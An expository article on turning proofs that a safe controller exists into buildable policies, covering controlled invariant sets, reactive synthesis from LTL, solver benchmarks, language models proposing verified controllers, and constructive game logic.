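# From proofs that a safe controller exists to policies that can be built

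## What a proof of a safe controller says and what a usable policy needs

A controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, is a program or device that repeatedly measures a system and chooses an action for it. Control theory and computer science contain many theorems of the form "some controller keeps this system safe for ever". A proof of such a theorem need not describe the controller, so it may leave an engineer with nothing to install. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025), a paper on verifying control systems, contains a theorem of this kind. Suppose that a function on the system's states is at most zero wherever the system can start and above zero at every unsafe state. Suppose also that from any state where the function is at most zero, some action leads to another such state. Then there exists a controller that keeps the system safe, but the theorem gives no rule for choosing the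 action.

The gap between proving that something exists and finding it is older than control theory. Classical mathematics accepts existence proofs that never identify the thing. The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* illustrates this with a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. The proof does not show which of the two pairs of numbers is the example.

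The missing object is a witness, something that makes an existence claim true. For a claim about controllers, the witness is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation the controller can observe. A constructive proof includes a method for producing every object it claims exists. Such a proof can still use contradiction to show that something does not exist. For example, constructive mathematicians accept a proof that no controller can save a car one metre from a wall at full speed if it assumes that some controller can and derives a contradiction. They reject the step from "it cannot be that no controller works" to "some controller works", because the argument does not produce the controller.

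### Safety as a game

Engineers call the system under control the plant. At each step the plant is in a state x, and the controller applies an action u. A disturbance w, which the controller does not choose, also acts on the plant, such as wind or a slippery road. The mathematical model of the plant is a function f that gives the next state, f(x, u, w). The plant running under one particular policy is called the closed loop. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally defines a safety property as a requirement that some "bad thing" does not happen during an execution. For a plant, the bad thing is entering an unsafe state.

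Since nobody knows the disturbance in advance, it is cautious to treat it as an opponent's move. The result is a safety game, which the controller wins if no unsafe state ever occurs, whatever the disturbance does. Bertsekas (1972) set up the problem this way in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, assuming a known set of values that the disturbance can take but no probabilities for them. Asarin, Maler and colleagues, in *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata*, trace this picture of a controller playing against its environment to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games, where a policy is called a strategy.

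When a controller's actions are limited, some states inside the permitted region may lead to a violation whatever admissible actions it takes, as *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The controller therefore needs a controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe states from each of which some action keeps the system in the set against every disturbance. Any union of such sets is also controlled invariant, because an action that keeps the system in one of the sets also keeps it in the union. Hence there is a largest controlled invariant set. In a safety game, this is the winning region, the set of all states from which the controller can win.

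### A vehicle in front of a wall

A vehicle is d metres from a wall and moves at speed v, where d is a whole number and v is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 to a new speed v′, which must also be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The vehicle then moves v′ metres towards the wall. If v′ is above 0, the vehicle may also slip one metre further. This slip is the disturbance. A state is unsafe if d is below 0.

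The computation of the winning region starts with every state that is safe now, meaning d ≥ 0 at any speed. It then removes each state in which every available action lets the disturbance push the vehicle out of the set. At speeds 0 and 1, the controller can choose v′ = 0 and keep the vehicle where it is, so no states are removed. At speed 2, the lowest speed it can choose is v′ = 1, which may use up 2 metres, so states with d below 2 are removed. At speed 3, the lowest is v′ = 2, which may use up 3 metres, so states with d below 3 are removed.

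One round is not enough, because the state with d = 3 and v = 3 remains after it. Braking from that state to speed 2 leaves the vehicle at d = 0 in the worst case, and the first round removes the state with d = 0 and v = 2. In the second round, braking from speed 3 may use up 3 metres and must leave at least 2, so the smallest safe distance at speed 3 rises to 5 metres. A third round removes nothing, so the computation stops.

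| Speed | Least distance at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Seven states have been removed, two at speed 2 and five at speed 3, and all are lost. Whatever the controller does, the disturbance can cause a crash at the next step from a state removed in round 1, and within two steps from a state removed in round 2. For example, from d = 4 and v = 3, the hardest braking followed by a slip leads to d = 1 and v = 2, and repeating this leads to d = −1. Every remaining state has an action that leads only to remaining states. The remaining set is therefore the winning region.

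The policy follows from the winning region by arithmetic. A new speed is permissible if the vehicle is still in the region after the worst slip. Speed 0 uses no distance, so it is permissible whenever the vehicle can brake to it, which it can from speeds 0 and 1. Speed 1 may use 2 metres and needs none afterwards, so it requires d ≥ 2. Speed 2 may use 3 metres and needs 2 afterwards, so it requires d ≥ 5. Speed 3 may use 4 metres and needs 5 afterwards, so it requires d ≥ 9. If the vehicle starts at rest 12 metres from the wall and slips at every step, a controller that always picks the fastest permissible speed takes it through speeds 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Its distance from the wall falls to 10, 7, 4 and 2 metres, and it stops exactly at the wall.

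Bertsekas put the procedure in general form. For any set of states Z, let

R(Z) = the states x in Z for which some action u gives f(x, u, w) in Z for every possible w.

A set Z is controlled invariant exactly when it is a fixed point of R, meaning R(Z) = Z. The rounds in the vehicle example apply R repeatedly. Bertsekas also proved that if a control law that changes with time can keep the state in a region forever, then so can one that depends only on the current state. Asarin and colleagues explain that the repetition is necessary because deleting the dangerous moves once may leave some states with no moves. Their algorithm keeps state-action pairs, so it produces the policy along with the set.

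*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, cites the classical result that a finite game has a unique winning strategy that leaves the controller the most freedom. A program can compute this strategy in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. The strategy's list of permissible actions can also be used to filter another controller's choices, an arrangement known as a shield.

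### When plain search is a policy

In the vehicle example the set came first and the policy cost almost nothing afterwards. That holds generally.

*Search lemma.* Let S be a controlled invariant set. Suppose a program can decide whether a state belongs to S, list the available actions, and check whether a given action keeps the system in S under every disturbance. Then a program that measures the state, tries the actions in order, and applies the first one that passes the check is a policy that keeps the system safe forever from any starting state in S.

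*Proof.* Let the system be in a state x of S. Since S is controlled invariant, some action passes the check at x. If that action is nth in the list, the search ends after at most n checks. The action found keeps the system in S whatever the disturbance does. By induction, every search ends and the system never leaves S, which contains no unsafe state.

The membership test shows whether the guarantee covers the starting state. If the disturbance can take only finitely many values, the program can also use the test to check an action, by computing each possible next state and testing it. In the vehicle example, the program searches at most three actions and makes one comparison for each.

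The proof uses the fact that a suitable action exists, but not how that fact was established, so an entirely non-constructive argument is enough. If the list of actions is infinite, however, and the only reason to believe a suitable one exists is that its absence would be contradictory, the lemma depends on Markov's principle. Most constructive mathematicians distrust this principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an unbounded search that is sure to succeed, but with no guarantee of doing so before the end of the universe. A finite list doesn't raise this issue.

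When its conditions hold, the lemma also closes the gap in the theorem from *Control Closure Certificates*. For a plant without disturbance, the states where the function is at most zero form a controlled invariant set. If a program can evaluate the function's sign and the list of actions is finite, a loop over the actions implements the controller whose existence the theorem establishes. For the vehicle, subtracting d from the smallest safe distance at speed v gives such a function, once the third condition covers every slip.

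The difficulty, then, lies in obtaining a controlled invariant set. Every safe policy requires one, because the states that its closed loop can reach form such a set. In *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2016) explain that, for linear plants with bounded disturbances, any policy that respects the constraints must choose, at each state, among the actions that keep the system in the largest controlled invariant set. That set therefore determines all the safe policies. Yet even for linear plants, they described computing it as an open problem for most types of constraint.

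Stopping early gives nothing usable. Rungger and Tabuada note that the sets produced on the way to the fixed point are generally not invariant, so no safe policy follows from them. For example, the vehicle's set after round 1 still contains the doomed state with d = 3 and v = 3. Rungger and Tabuada offer two remedies. One allows a violation of the constraints, as small as the designer likes, and yields a set slightly too large. The other requires a small margin at every step and yields a set inside the largest one. For linear plants without disturbance, an older method works outwards from a resting point, adding the states from which the controller can reach it. Every intermediate set is then already invariant and gives a policy.

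The procedure may also never stop, and then even its limit can include unsafe states. Suppose that in some state the controller picks any whole number, after which the system counts down from it and crashes at zero. For any fixed number of steps, the controller can pick a number large enough to avoid a crash for that long, so no round removes the state. But every choice eventually leads to a crash. Bertsekas constructed a numerical system with this defect and gave conditions that rule it out, one of which is that the states and actions are finite in number.

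For infinite state spaces, *GenSys* (2021) presents a tool that represents sets of states as logical formulas. If the computation terminates, the tool finds the winning region and then extracts the strategy in one step. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019) learns a smaller set instead of the largest one. This set contains the starting states, and the opponent cannot force the system to leave it, which is enough for the search lemma.

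### Four demands on a usable policy

A policy in the mathematical sense may still be useless in a machine. To be usable, it must be computable by a program, be small and fast enough, work on physical hardware, and rest on a true model. Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee the others.

The logician Michael Rabin described a game in which one player has a winning strategy but no computable one. A smaller problem arises when distances are real numbers rather than the whole metres of the vehicle example. A computer handles a real number only through finite approximations, so no procedure can decide for every real d whether d is at least 5. When d is exactly 5, no finite number of digits may be enough to settle the question. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) discusses this problem for a car that must stop at a given point. Where a proof needs comparisons that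 a program can decide, the paper proposes comparing with a tolerance and accepting a slightly weaker guarantee, that the car stops within a chosen distance of the point.

Size and speed depend on how the set is stored. A table for the vehicle needs an entry for every combination of distance and speed, but the thresholds 0, 0, 2 and 5 contain the same information because more distance never makes a state less safe. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of order in a large class of plants. The method stores one threshold for each column of a grid and finds it by binary search. On three-dimensional grids, it computed invariant sets over 10⁹ cells in under 50 milliseconds and over 10¹⁴ cells in under two minutes. But a drone's position, orientation and rates of motion make twelve variables, and ten values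 for each already give 10¹² cells, so a few more values per variable make the grid too large to compute. Many plants also lack this order.

Physical hardware can break the unstated assumptions behind a proof. The vehicle's controller is assumed to know d exactly, but with a sensor that reads one metre too high, it would take the doomed state d = 4, v = 3 for a safe one. The search lemma also assumes that time comes in steps. In continuous time, picking any safe action at each instant can produce a rule that jumps so erratically that the equations of motion have no well-defined solution. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) therefore includes the existence of a well-defined solution among the things a safety claim has to establish, and warns that numerical tolerances in the software can cause such jumps. The time between control decisions may also vary. Bohrer and Platzer's driving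 model accounts for this by letting the opponent choose each interval, from half the maximum to the maximum.

The proof does not establish that the model is accurate. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats the assumed range of disturbances and the other modelling assumptions as a description of the operating conditions under which the guarantee should hold. If the real road allows two metres of slip, then from d = 5 and v = 3 the policy brakes to speed 2, the vehicle may travel 4 metres, and at d = 1 and v = 2 no permissible action is left. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a different road. The requirement itself can also be wrong. A vehicle that never moves satisfies the safety property, which is why Bohrer and Platzer require a single strategy both to stay safe and to reach the goal.

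Researchers disagree about where the safe set, and with it the policy, should come from. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm decides whether any controller satisfies a formal specification and builds one in the process if it exists. Some logicians write constructive proofs, from which they can extract the policy as a program. Others use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers or other data has a solution, and recover the witness from the solver's proof. Control engineers often look for a certificate, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines as a function whose properties prove safety, and derive a formula for the action from it. (Complexity theorists use the same word for a witness that one can verify efficiently.) Other researchers start with a policy, often a learned one, and then prove that its closed loop is safe. *Verification-Guided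 Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) does this by computing a set that contains every state the closed loop can visit. If that set contains an unsafe state, the method changes the policy's actions in some regions of the state space and keeps the rest. Some designers run an unverified controller and switch to the extracted policy when the system is about to leave the safe set.

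## Reactive synthesis, where deciding existence builds the controller

In the vehicle example, a single computation both found the states from which the controller can win and produced its policy. Researchers in reactive synthesis have shown that the same is true for many objectives besides safety, as long as the game is finite.

In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of finding a circuit that meets a given requirement relating its input stream to its output stream. The circuit receives inputs endlessly and must produce an output at every step, so each output can depend only on the inputs so far. The formal statement of the requirement is the specification, which is realizable if some controller satisfies it for every allowed stream of inputs.

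Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between the circuit and its environment. Their theorem covers games on a finite graph with a regular winning condition, meaning that a finite automaton can determine the winner from the infinite sequence of moves. Regular conditions include safety and also liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as an answer to every request. In every such game one player has a winning strategy. An algorithm decides which player and constructs a winning strategy that a finite-state machine can follow.

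For finite games, the algorithm that decides whether a winning controller exists also constructs one whenever there is one. If none exists, it constructs a strategy for the environment that defeats every controller. The constructive mathematicians' objection therefore does not arise here, because the algorithm produces an explicit strategy in either case.

### Why finite memory is enough

The vehicle's policy depends only on the current state, but liveness can also require memory. Suppose a robot in a corridor between two rooms must visit both again and again. A policy that depends only on the robot's position always turns the same way out of the corridor, so the robot never enters the other room. One bit of memory solves this, but it isn't obvious that a finite amount is enough in general, because the history of a play grows without limit.

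Gurevich and Harrington's *Trees, Automata, and Games* (1982) gave a short proof that if the winner depends only on which states are visited infinitely often, one of the players can win with finite memory. Büchi had already proved the same kind of result by a much more complicated argument. In Gurevich and Harrington's proof, the winning player chooses every move from the later appearance record alone, which is a list of the states visited so far, ordered by their latest visit. When the play reaches a state, the player moves it to the end of the list, or adds it there if it is new. After the visits A, B, A, C, for example, the record is B, A, C. The number of possible records is finite, with at most n! orders once all n states have appeared.

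The proof is by induction on the number of states that matter. Player 0 is the player who wins if all of these states recur forever, and player 1 is the opponent. The proof sets aside every position from which player 1 has a winning strategy of the required kind. If the play starts in one of them, the theorem holds. Otherwise player 0 aims for a state that has not appeared yet. Once all have appeared, player 0 aims for the one at the front of the record, which has gone longest without a visit.

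When player 0 can force a visit to the target, each move reduces the number of moves still needed. After the visit, the target goes to the end of the record and another state becomes the target. When player 1 can prevent the visit, the play stays inside a smaller game, with one state fewer to consider, for as long as player 1 does so. By the induction hypothesis, one of the players wins that game using the record. Positions where player 1 wins have already been set aside in the proof, so player 0 has a winning strategy there and follows it. If player 1 leaves the smaller game, player 0 can again force the visit. In the end, either all the states recur forever or the play settles in a smaller game that player 0 wins.

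Under this strategy, the robot heads for the room it has gone longest without visiting. The record often takes more memory than a game needs, though for some games every winning strategy is enormous.

### From a formula to a circuit

Most reactive synthesis tools take specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step".

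A small example is an arbiter, which shares one resource between two clients. At each step the clients may send requests r1 and r2, and the arbiter then answers with grants g1 and g2. The specification has three requirements:

- The arbiter never serves both clients at once: G ¬(g1 ∧ g2).
- It serves only a client that is requesting: G(g1 → r1) and G(g2 → r2).
- Every request eventually leads to a grant: G(r1 → F g1) and G(r2 → F g2).

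This specification is unrealizable. The environment wins by having both clients request in the first step and never again. The arbiter can serve only one of them, and a later grant to the other would break the second requirement. This strategy points to an assumption the designer forgot, that a refused client keeps its request on: G((r1 ∧ ¬g1) → X r1), and likewise for client 2. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (Ye and Ruess, 2024) describes a method that derives such assumptions automatically from failed attempts. In one of its examples, b must follow every a and must never occur twice in a row. No controller can satisfy both requirements if a occurs in two consecutive steps, so the repair is to assume that it doesn't.

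With the assumption added, the arbiter's specification is realizable, and a solver can take it through the following stages.

**Automaton.** The solver translates the formula into an automaton that follows the play and accepts exactly the infinite plays that satisfy it. The automaton must be deterministic because the controller has to act at each step without knowing the future. For the arbiter, the simplest approach is to treat the assumption as a rule that limits the environment's moves. The automaton rejects a play as soon as a forbidden grant occurs. Otherwise it keeps a pointer to one client and switches to the other after every step that does not leave the current client waiting. Since refused requests stay on, every request leads to a grant exactly when the pointer switches infinitely often.

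**Game.** The states of the automaton become the positions of a game. Each of 2 × 4 = 8 positions combines a pointer value with a set of clients left waiting, and a ninth represents a play the controller has already lost. In each round the environment chooses requests and the controller chooses grants.

The controller can win from all eight positions by serving the client at the pointer if it requests, and otherwise serving the other client if that one does. The client at the pointer then never waits, so the pointer switches at every step.

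**State machine.** The rule does not depend on who was waiting, because the current requests already include those held over. The eight positions therefore collapse into two states. The result is a Mealy machine, a state machine whose output depends on its state and the current input:

| State | No request | Only client 1 requests | Only client 2 requests | Both request | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
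| A | no grant | grant 1 | grant 2 | grant 1 | B |
| B | no grant | grant 1 | grant 2 | grant 2 | A |

**Circuit.** One memory bit p is enough, with p = 0 in state A and p = 1 in state B. It flips at every step, and the outputs are

g1 = r1 ∧ (¬r2 ∨ ¬p) and g2 = r2 ∧ (¬r1 ∨ p).

Every request leads to a grant within two steps. A single-state machine would not work, because it would answer simultaneous requests the same way every time. If both clients requested at every step, at least one would wait forever.

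*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a solver that interleaves these stages. It builds the automaton piece by piece and repeatedly checks whether the part built so far is enough to decide the winner. A machine-learning model predicts which pieces are worth building first. A bad prediction slows the solver but cannot produce a wrong controller, since the game-solving algorithm still has to find a winning strategy.

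### The doubly exponential cost and two ways round it

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that realizability for LTL is complete for doubly exponential time. Roughly, the worst-case time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. This is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Completeness means that every problem solvable within such a bound reduces to this one, so no algorithm can avoid the growth on all formulas. In the pipeline, this growth occurs in the first stage, because the deterministic automaton can have doubly exponentially many states.

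One way round the cost is to restrict the formulas. The fragment called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, has specifications whose liveness part has the form

(GF φ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF φₘ) → (GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₙ).

GF φ means that φ holds infinitely often, and each φ and ψ is a condition on a single step. So if the environment keeps meeting its conditions, the controller must keep meeting its own. Ye and Ruess report that an algorithm can decide realizability for GR(1) in time N³, where N is the size of the state space. It is faster because it skips the slow translation. The designer describes the state space and its allowed moves directly, and the solver then runs three nested fixed-point computations like the one for the vehicle. The arbiter fits this form, with "client 1 is not left waiting" and "client 2 is not left waiting" as the two conditions on the controller. But N doubles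 with each additional Boolean variable, so a running time polynomial in N can still be exponential in the length of the specification.

Ye and Ruess propose a larger fragment, GXU, for rules such as "when T happens, do A until R". Their method compiles each rule directly into a small machine and then checks the rules for conflicts. They claim that this decides realizability in time cubic in the length of the specification. As stated, this cannot be true unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. GXU allows G φ for any Boolean formula φ. If φ mentions only outputs, G φ is realizable exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies φ, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

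Bounded synthesis, which Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, restricts the controllers instead. It fixes a number of states and searches for a controller of that size that satisfies the formula. A solver is given logical constraints whose unknowns are the machine's transitions and outputs, and any solution describes a correct machine. The search starts with one state and adds another each time the solver finds no solution. For the arbiter, it fails at one state and succeeds at two. The method avoids the deterministic automaton, and the first controller it finds has the fewest possible states. If the specification is unrealizable, however, the search could go on for an impractically long time, so a second search runs in parallel for a winning strategy for the environment. One of the searches must succeed, because by the Büchi-Landweber theorem either the controller or the environment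 has a finite-state winning strategy.

### What current solvers manage

The yearly competition SYNTCOMP compares synthesis tools on a common set of specifications. Strix won its LTL tracks from 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) then reported that the first version of its solver had won the realizability tracks. In 2025, ltlsynt won the LTL tracks. The results of the 2026 competition were due at the SYNT workshop.

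For *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský and colleagues reran these tools on the 1,585 LTL specifications of the 2025 competition, with 30 minutes for each. They counted deciding realizability, building a Mealy machine and building a circuit as separate tasks.

| Solver | Decided realizability | Built a Mealy machine | Built a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML, first version | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
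| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

These measurements, which are the developers' own, also show how far deciding that a controller exists and building it are one task in practice. SemML 2.0 built circuits for 37 fewer specifications than it decided, and ltlsynt for 106 fewer. A winning strategy is a controller in principle, but writing it as a compact circuit can still take longer than the time limit allows. The size of the gap depends largely on engineering. The first version of SemML, which extracted circuits by textbook methods, built them for 88 fewer specifications than it decided.

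The competition set is harder than the totals make it look. All four tools solved 924 of the specifications in under 10 seconds, and none solved another 128 within 30 minutes, so only the remaining few hundred show differences between the tools.

### Language models that guess and model checkers that verify

A language model, rather than a game-solving algorithm, can propose a controller, and a model checker can then verify it. A model checker is a program that either proves that every run of a design satisfies a specification or returns a run that violates it. Two groups tried this in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

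*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 433 specifications from the 2025 competition that were marked as realizable. GPT-5 had one attempt per specification, with a medium reasoning setting and no feedback. It produced 229 correct controllers in the model checker's input language, but only 150 in the competition's low-level circuit format. Within 10 minutes per specification, ltlsynt produced 396, and its successes took 4.6 seconds on average, against 107 for GPT-5. Qwen, a smaller open model, was allowed unlimited attempts within 10 minutes but solved only 50 in its better format.

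In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues had newer models, at their highest reasoning settings, write controllers in Verilog, a standard hardware description language. If the model checker found a violation, the model received the violating run and tried again, up to twice. If the model classified a specification as unrealizable, it instead wrote a strategy for the environment, which the model checker also verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 specifications at the first attempt, 1,449 after one round of feedback and 1,467 after two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 1,193 to 1,355 with feedback. For comparison, ltlsynt solved 1,297 in the 2025 competition. GPT-5.5's success depended mostly on long reasoning, since it solved only 123 specifications with reasoning switched off.

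The result is strong, but two of the comparisons need correcting. GPT-5's earlier success rate was 53%, since Egolf and colleagues tried only 433 specifications and 229 succeeded. *Natural Synthesis* lists those successes out of 1,586, which gives 14%. It also leaves out SemML 2.0, which produced 1,375 circuits. GPT-5.5 leads SemML 2.0 by 92 circuits, compared with 170 for ltlsynt, although the machines and time limits were different. The competition's specifications are public, so the models may have seen some in training, although Schmitt and colleagues removed names and comments that could serve as hints.

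A language model is not a decision procedure, so its failure to find a controller doesn't show that none exists. But the Büchi-Landweber theorem guarantees that there is always either a finite-state controller or a finite-state strategy for the environment, and a model checker can in principle verify both. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt, of which 640 were realizable and 752 were not. In each case, the verified machine proves whether the specification is realizable, regardless of how the model found it.

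That guarantee weakens when a single design has to work for any number of clients. This problem, called parameterized synthesis, is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. In *Natural Synthesis*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote general designs that passed the checks for about 38 of 57 such specifications, but the model checker could only test particular numbers of clients, so the designs could still fail with more. Synthesis over infinite state spaces is also undecidable, and *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (2025) approaches it by solving finite approximations and refining them when they give misleading results.

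### Large circuits and how to read them

Engineers who might use synthesis complain that the extracted circuit, even if it is correct, can be far larger than a human design and impossible to follow. Such a circuit is costly to build and difficult to change.

Better extraction partly addresses this. SemML 2.0 keeps several winning actions open in each state for as long as possible, because choosing early can prevent two states from merging later. It then groups states that can give the same outputs and move to the same groups, using a logical solver to search for the smallest number of groups. Next it tries different ways of encoding the remaining states as bits, simplifies the resulting formulas and keeps the smallest circuit.

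The competition's quality score measures the effect. A tool gets 2 points for matching the smallest circuit built by any tool in the comparison, and 1 point for a circuit ten times that size. On the realizable specifications it solved, the first version of SemML averaged 1.38 points, which corresponds to circuits about four times the smallest size. SemML 2.0 averages 1.82, or about one and a half times the smallest size, close to Strix at 1.85. A faster mode of SemML 2.0 skips the slowest reductions and builds 17 more circuits, but its average falls to 1.59, or about two and a half times the smallest size. The score does not measure how the circuits compare with hand-made ones.

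Readability also depends on the language of the output. One specification in *Natural Synthesis* is for a detector that signals when all 27 clients have reported since its last signal. A Mealy machine needs a separate state for each set of clients that may have reported so far, about 134 million states in total. The synthesized Verilog program stores the set in a 27-bit register and is under twenty lines long. An engineer could read it in a minute and adapt it to 28 clients by changing a few numbers.

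In SemML, each state of the automaton is also labelled with temporal formulas that describe what the controller still has to achieve from there. Křetínský and colleagues suggest that these formulas could be used to explain a controller's behaviour while it runs, but leave this to future work.

People can also use a synthesized circuit without reading it. Few programmers read the machine code that a compiler produces, and a model checker gives stronger evidence of correctness than a human reader could. But when Egolf and colleagues checked the 396 circuits from ltlsynt, the model checker failed to finish on 42 of them within 10 minutes, so the only evidence that those 42 were correct was that ltlsynt had produced them.

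## Constructive proofs as control programs

The algorithms for finite games build a controller whenever one exists. They do not cover systems such as a car, whose position and speed are real numbers that change continuously between decisions. No algorithm can find a winning policy for systems of this kind in every case. A person may still be able to prove that a particular system has a winning policy, and a constructive proof contains that policy as a program.

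### Proofs as programs

Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, a statement describes some data, and a constructive proof of the statement is data that fits the description.

| Statement | What a constructive proof of it contains |
|---|---|
| A and B | a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | a proof of one of them, with a label telling which |
| if A, then B | a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
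| not A | a program that turns any proof of A into a contradiction |
| there is a y with P(y) | a value y and a proof of P(y) |
| for every x, P(x) | a program that turns any x into a proof of P(x) |

A constructive proof of "for every x there is a y with P(x, y)" is a program that takes x and returns a y, along with a proof that P(x, y) holds. A proof by cases becomes an if-statement, and a proof by induction becomes a loop.

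The vehicle in front of a wall is a small example. Its winning region contains the states with at least 0, 0, 2 and 5 metres left at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3. The claim is that every state in the region has a new speed that keeps the vehicle in the region even if it slips. At speeds 0 and 1, the new speed is 0, and the vehicle stays where it is. At speed 2, the new speed is 1, which uses at most the 2 metres available. At speed 3, the new speed is 2, which uses at most 3 metres and leaves the 2 that speed 2 needs. As a program, this proof is "if v ≤ 1, return 0; otherwise return v − 1", a controller that always brakes. Another proof of the same claim that used the fastest permissible speed would be a different controller.

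Classical logic also accepts the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for every statement A. For example, it can be used to prove that for every computer program p there is a number y such that p, if it ever halts, halts within y steps. Either p halts or it doesn't. If it halts, let y be the number of steps it takes. If it never halts, let y be 0. This proof is complete in classical logic, but it gives no way to find y because it doesn't settle which case holds. No other proof could give a way either, because we could then run p for y steps and learn whether it ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every p. A constructive proof of "A or not A" needs a label for which of the two is true, and no program can compute that label for the statement "p halts" for every p.

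### Angel and Demon

Game logic, which Rohit Parikh introduced in 1983, applies logical proof to games between two players called Angel and Demon. Each game is a short program that leaves some choices to the players. In control problems, Angel is the controller and Demon is the environment. *Constructive Game Logic* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) gives a constructive version for games whose variables are fractions. Their *Constructive Hybrid Games* extends it to hybrid games, in which the players' moves alternate with motion that follows differential equations.

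The formulas ⟨α⟩φ and [α]φ, in the convention of *Constructive Game Logic*, both mean that Angel can play the game α so that φ holds at the end. Angel makes the choices in ⟨α⟩φ, and Demon makes them in [α]φ. A further operator swaps the roles for part of a game, so that the players can take turns. The contents of a proof depend on who makes the choice:

| Move | Proof of ⟨α⟩φ, where Angel chooses | Proof of [α]φ, where Demon chooses |
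|---|---|---|
| Pass a test ψ or lose | a proof of ψ and a proof of φ | a program that turns any proof of ψ into a proof of φ |
| Set x to any number | a program that computes the number, and a proof that φ then holds | a program that proves φ for any number it receives |
| Play one of two games | a label for one game and a strategy for it | a strategy for each game |
| Repeat a game | a rule for stopping or continuing after each round, which must stop eventually | an invariant that holds at the start, survives every round and implies φ |
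| Let the motion run | a duration, a solution of the equations, and a proof that φ then holds | a program that proves φ for every permitted duration |

*Constructive Game Logic* includes a version of Nim among its examples. Two players, Angel and Demon, take turns subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from a counter, and whoever empties it loses. Suppose Demon moves first and the counter leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The proof that Angel wins gives a reply to each of Demon's possible moves. Angel subtracts 3 after 1, 2 after 2, and 1 after 3. These replies are Angel's policy. Each pair of moves removes 4, so the remainder is 1 whenever Demon has to move. This invariant shows that the policy wins, because the counter eventually reaches 1 on Demon's turn and Demon has to empty it.

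Parikh's logic and Platzer's earlier version for hybrid games are both classical. A proof in either may split into cases on whether any given statement is true or false, so the strategy it describes may have to branch on a condition that no program can decide. Such a proof shows only that a winning strategy exists. In the constructive logics, Angel can branch only where a program can decide which way to go. Demon has no such restriction and may even choose numbers that no program can compute, because Demon represents the environment, such as wind or traffic, which need not follow a program. Bohrer and Platzer describe, on paper, an algorithm that computes a strategy from any constructive proof that a player wins.

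### Stopping a car exactly at its goal

In the main example in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, a car starts at rest at position 0 on a straight road and must stop exactly at position g without passing it. In each round, Angel picks an acceleration between −B and A. Demon then picks how long the car moves before Angel's next choice, from T/2 to T. Without the lower limit, Demon could halve the interval in every round, and infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time without the car reaching g.

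Let C be the smaller of A and B. A car at speed v that brakes at rate C needs a distance of v²/2C to stop, so at every position x it must satisfy v²/2C ≤ g − x. Angel doesn't know how long the round will last and plans for the longest possible one. With acceleration a, the car would then reach speed v + aT at position x + vT + aT²/2. The greatest acceleration that Angel can risk leaves exactly the braking distance:

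(v + aT)²/2C = g − (x + vT + aT²/2).

This is a quadratic equation in a, and the solution that Angel needs is

a* = (√(C²T² + 8C(g − x) − 4CTv) − CT − 2v) / 2T.

Angel applies min(C, a*). Suppose C = 1, T = 1 and g = 8, and Demon always waits the full second. The car accelerates at rate 1 for two seconds and reaches position 2 at speed 2. In the third round a* is about 0.70, which takes the car to position 4.35 at speed 2.70, exactly its braking distance from the goal. After that a* is −1 in every round, and the car comes to rest at 8.

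Angel's program can compute min(C, a*) to any accuracy without deciding whether a* has fallen below C, which is when full acceleration has to end. No program can decide this for all real numbers, just as none can decide whether a real distance is at least 5 metres. To compute the minimum, the program reads the two numbers digit by digit and outputs each digit on which they agree. At the first difference, it starts copying the smaller number. If the numbers are equal, it never finds a difference, but every digit it outputs is still correct.

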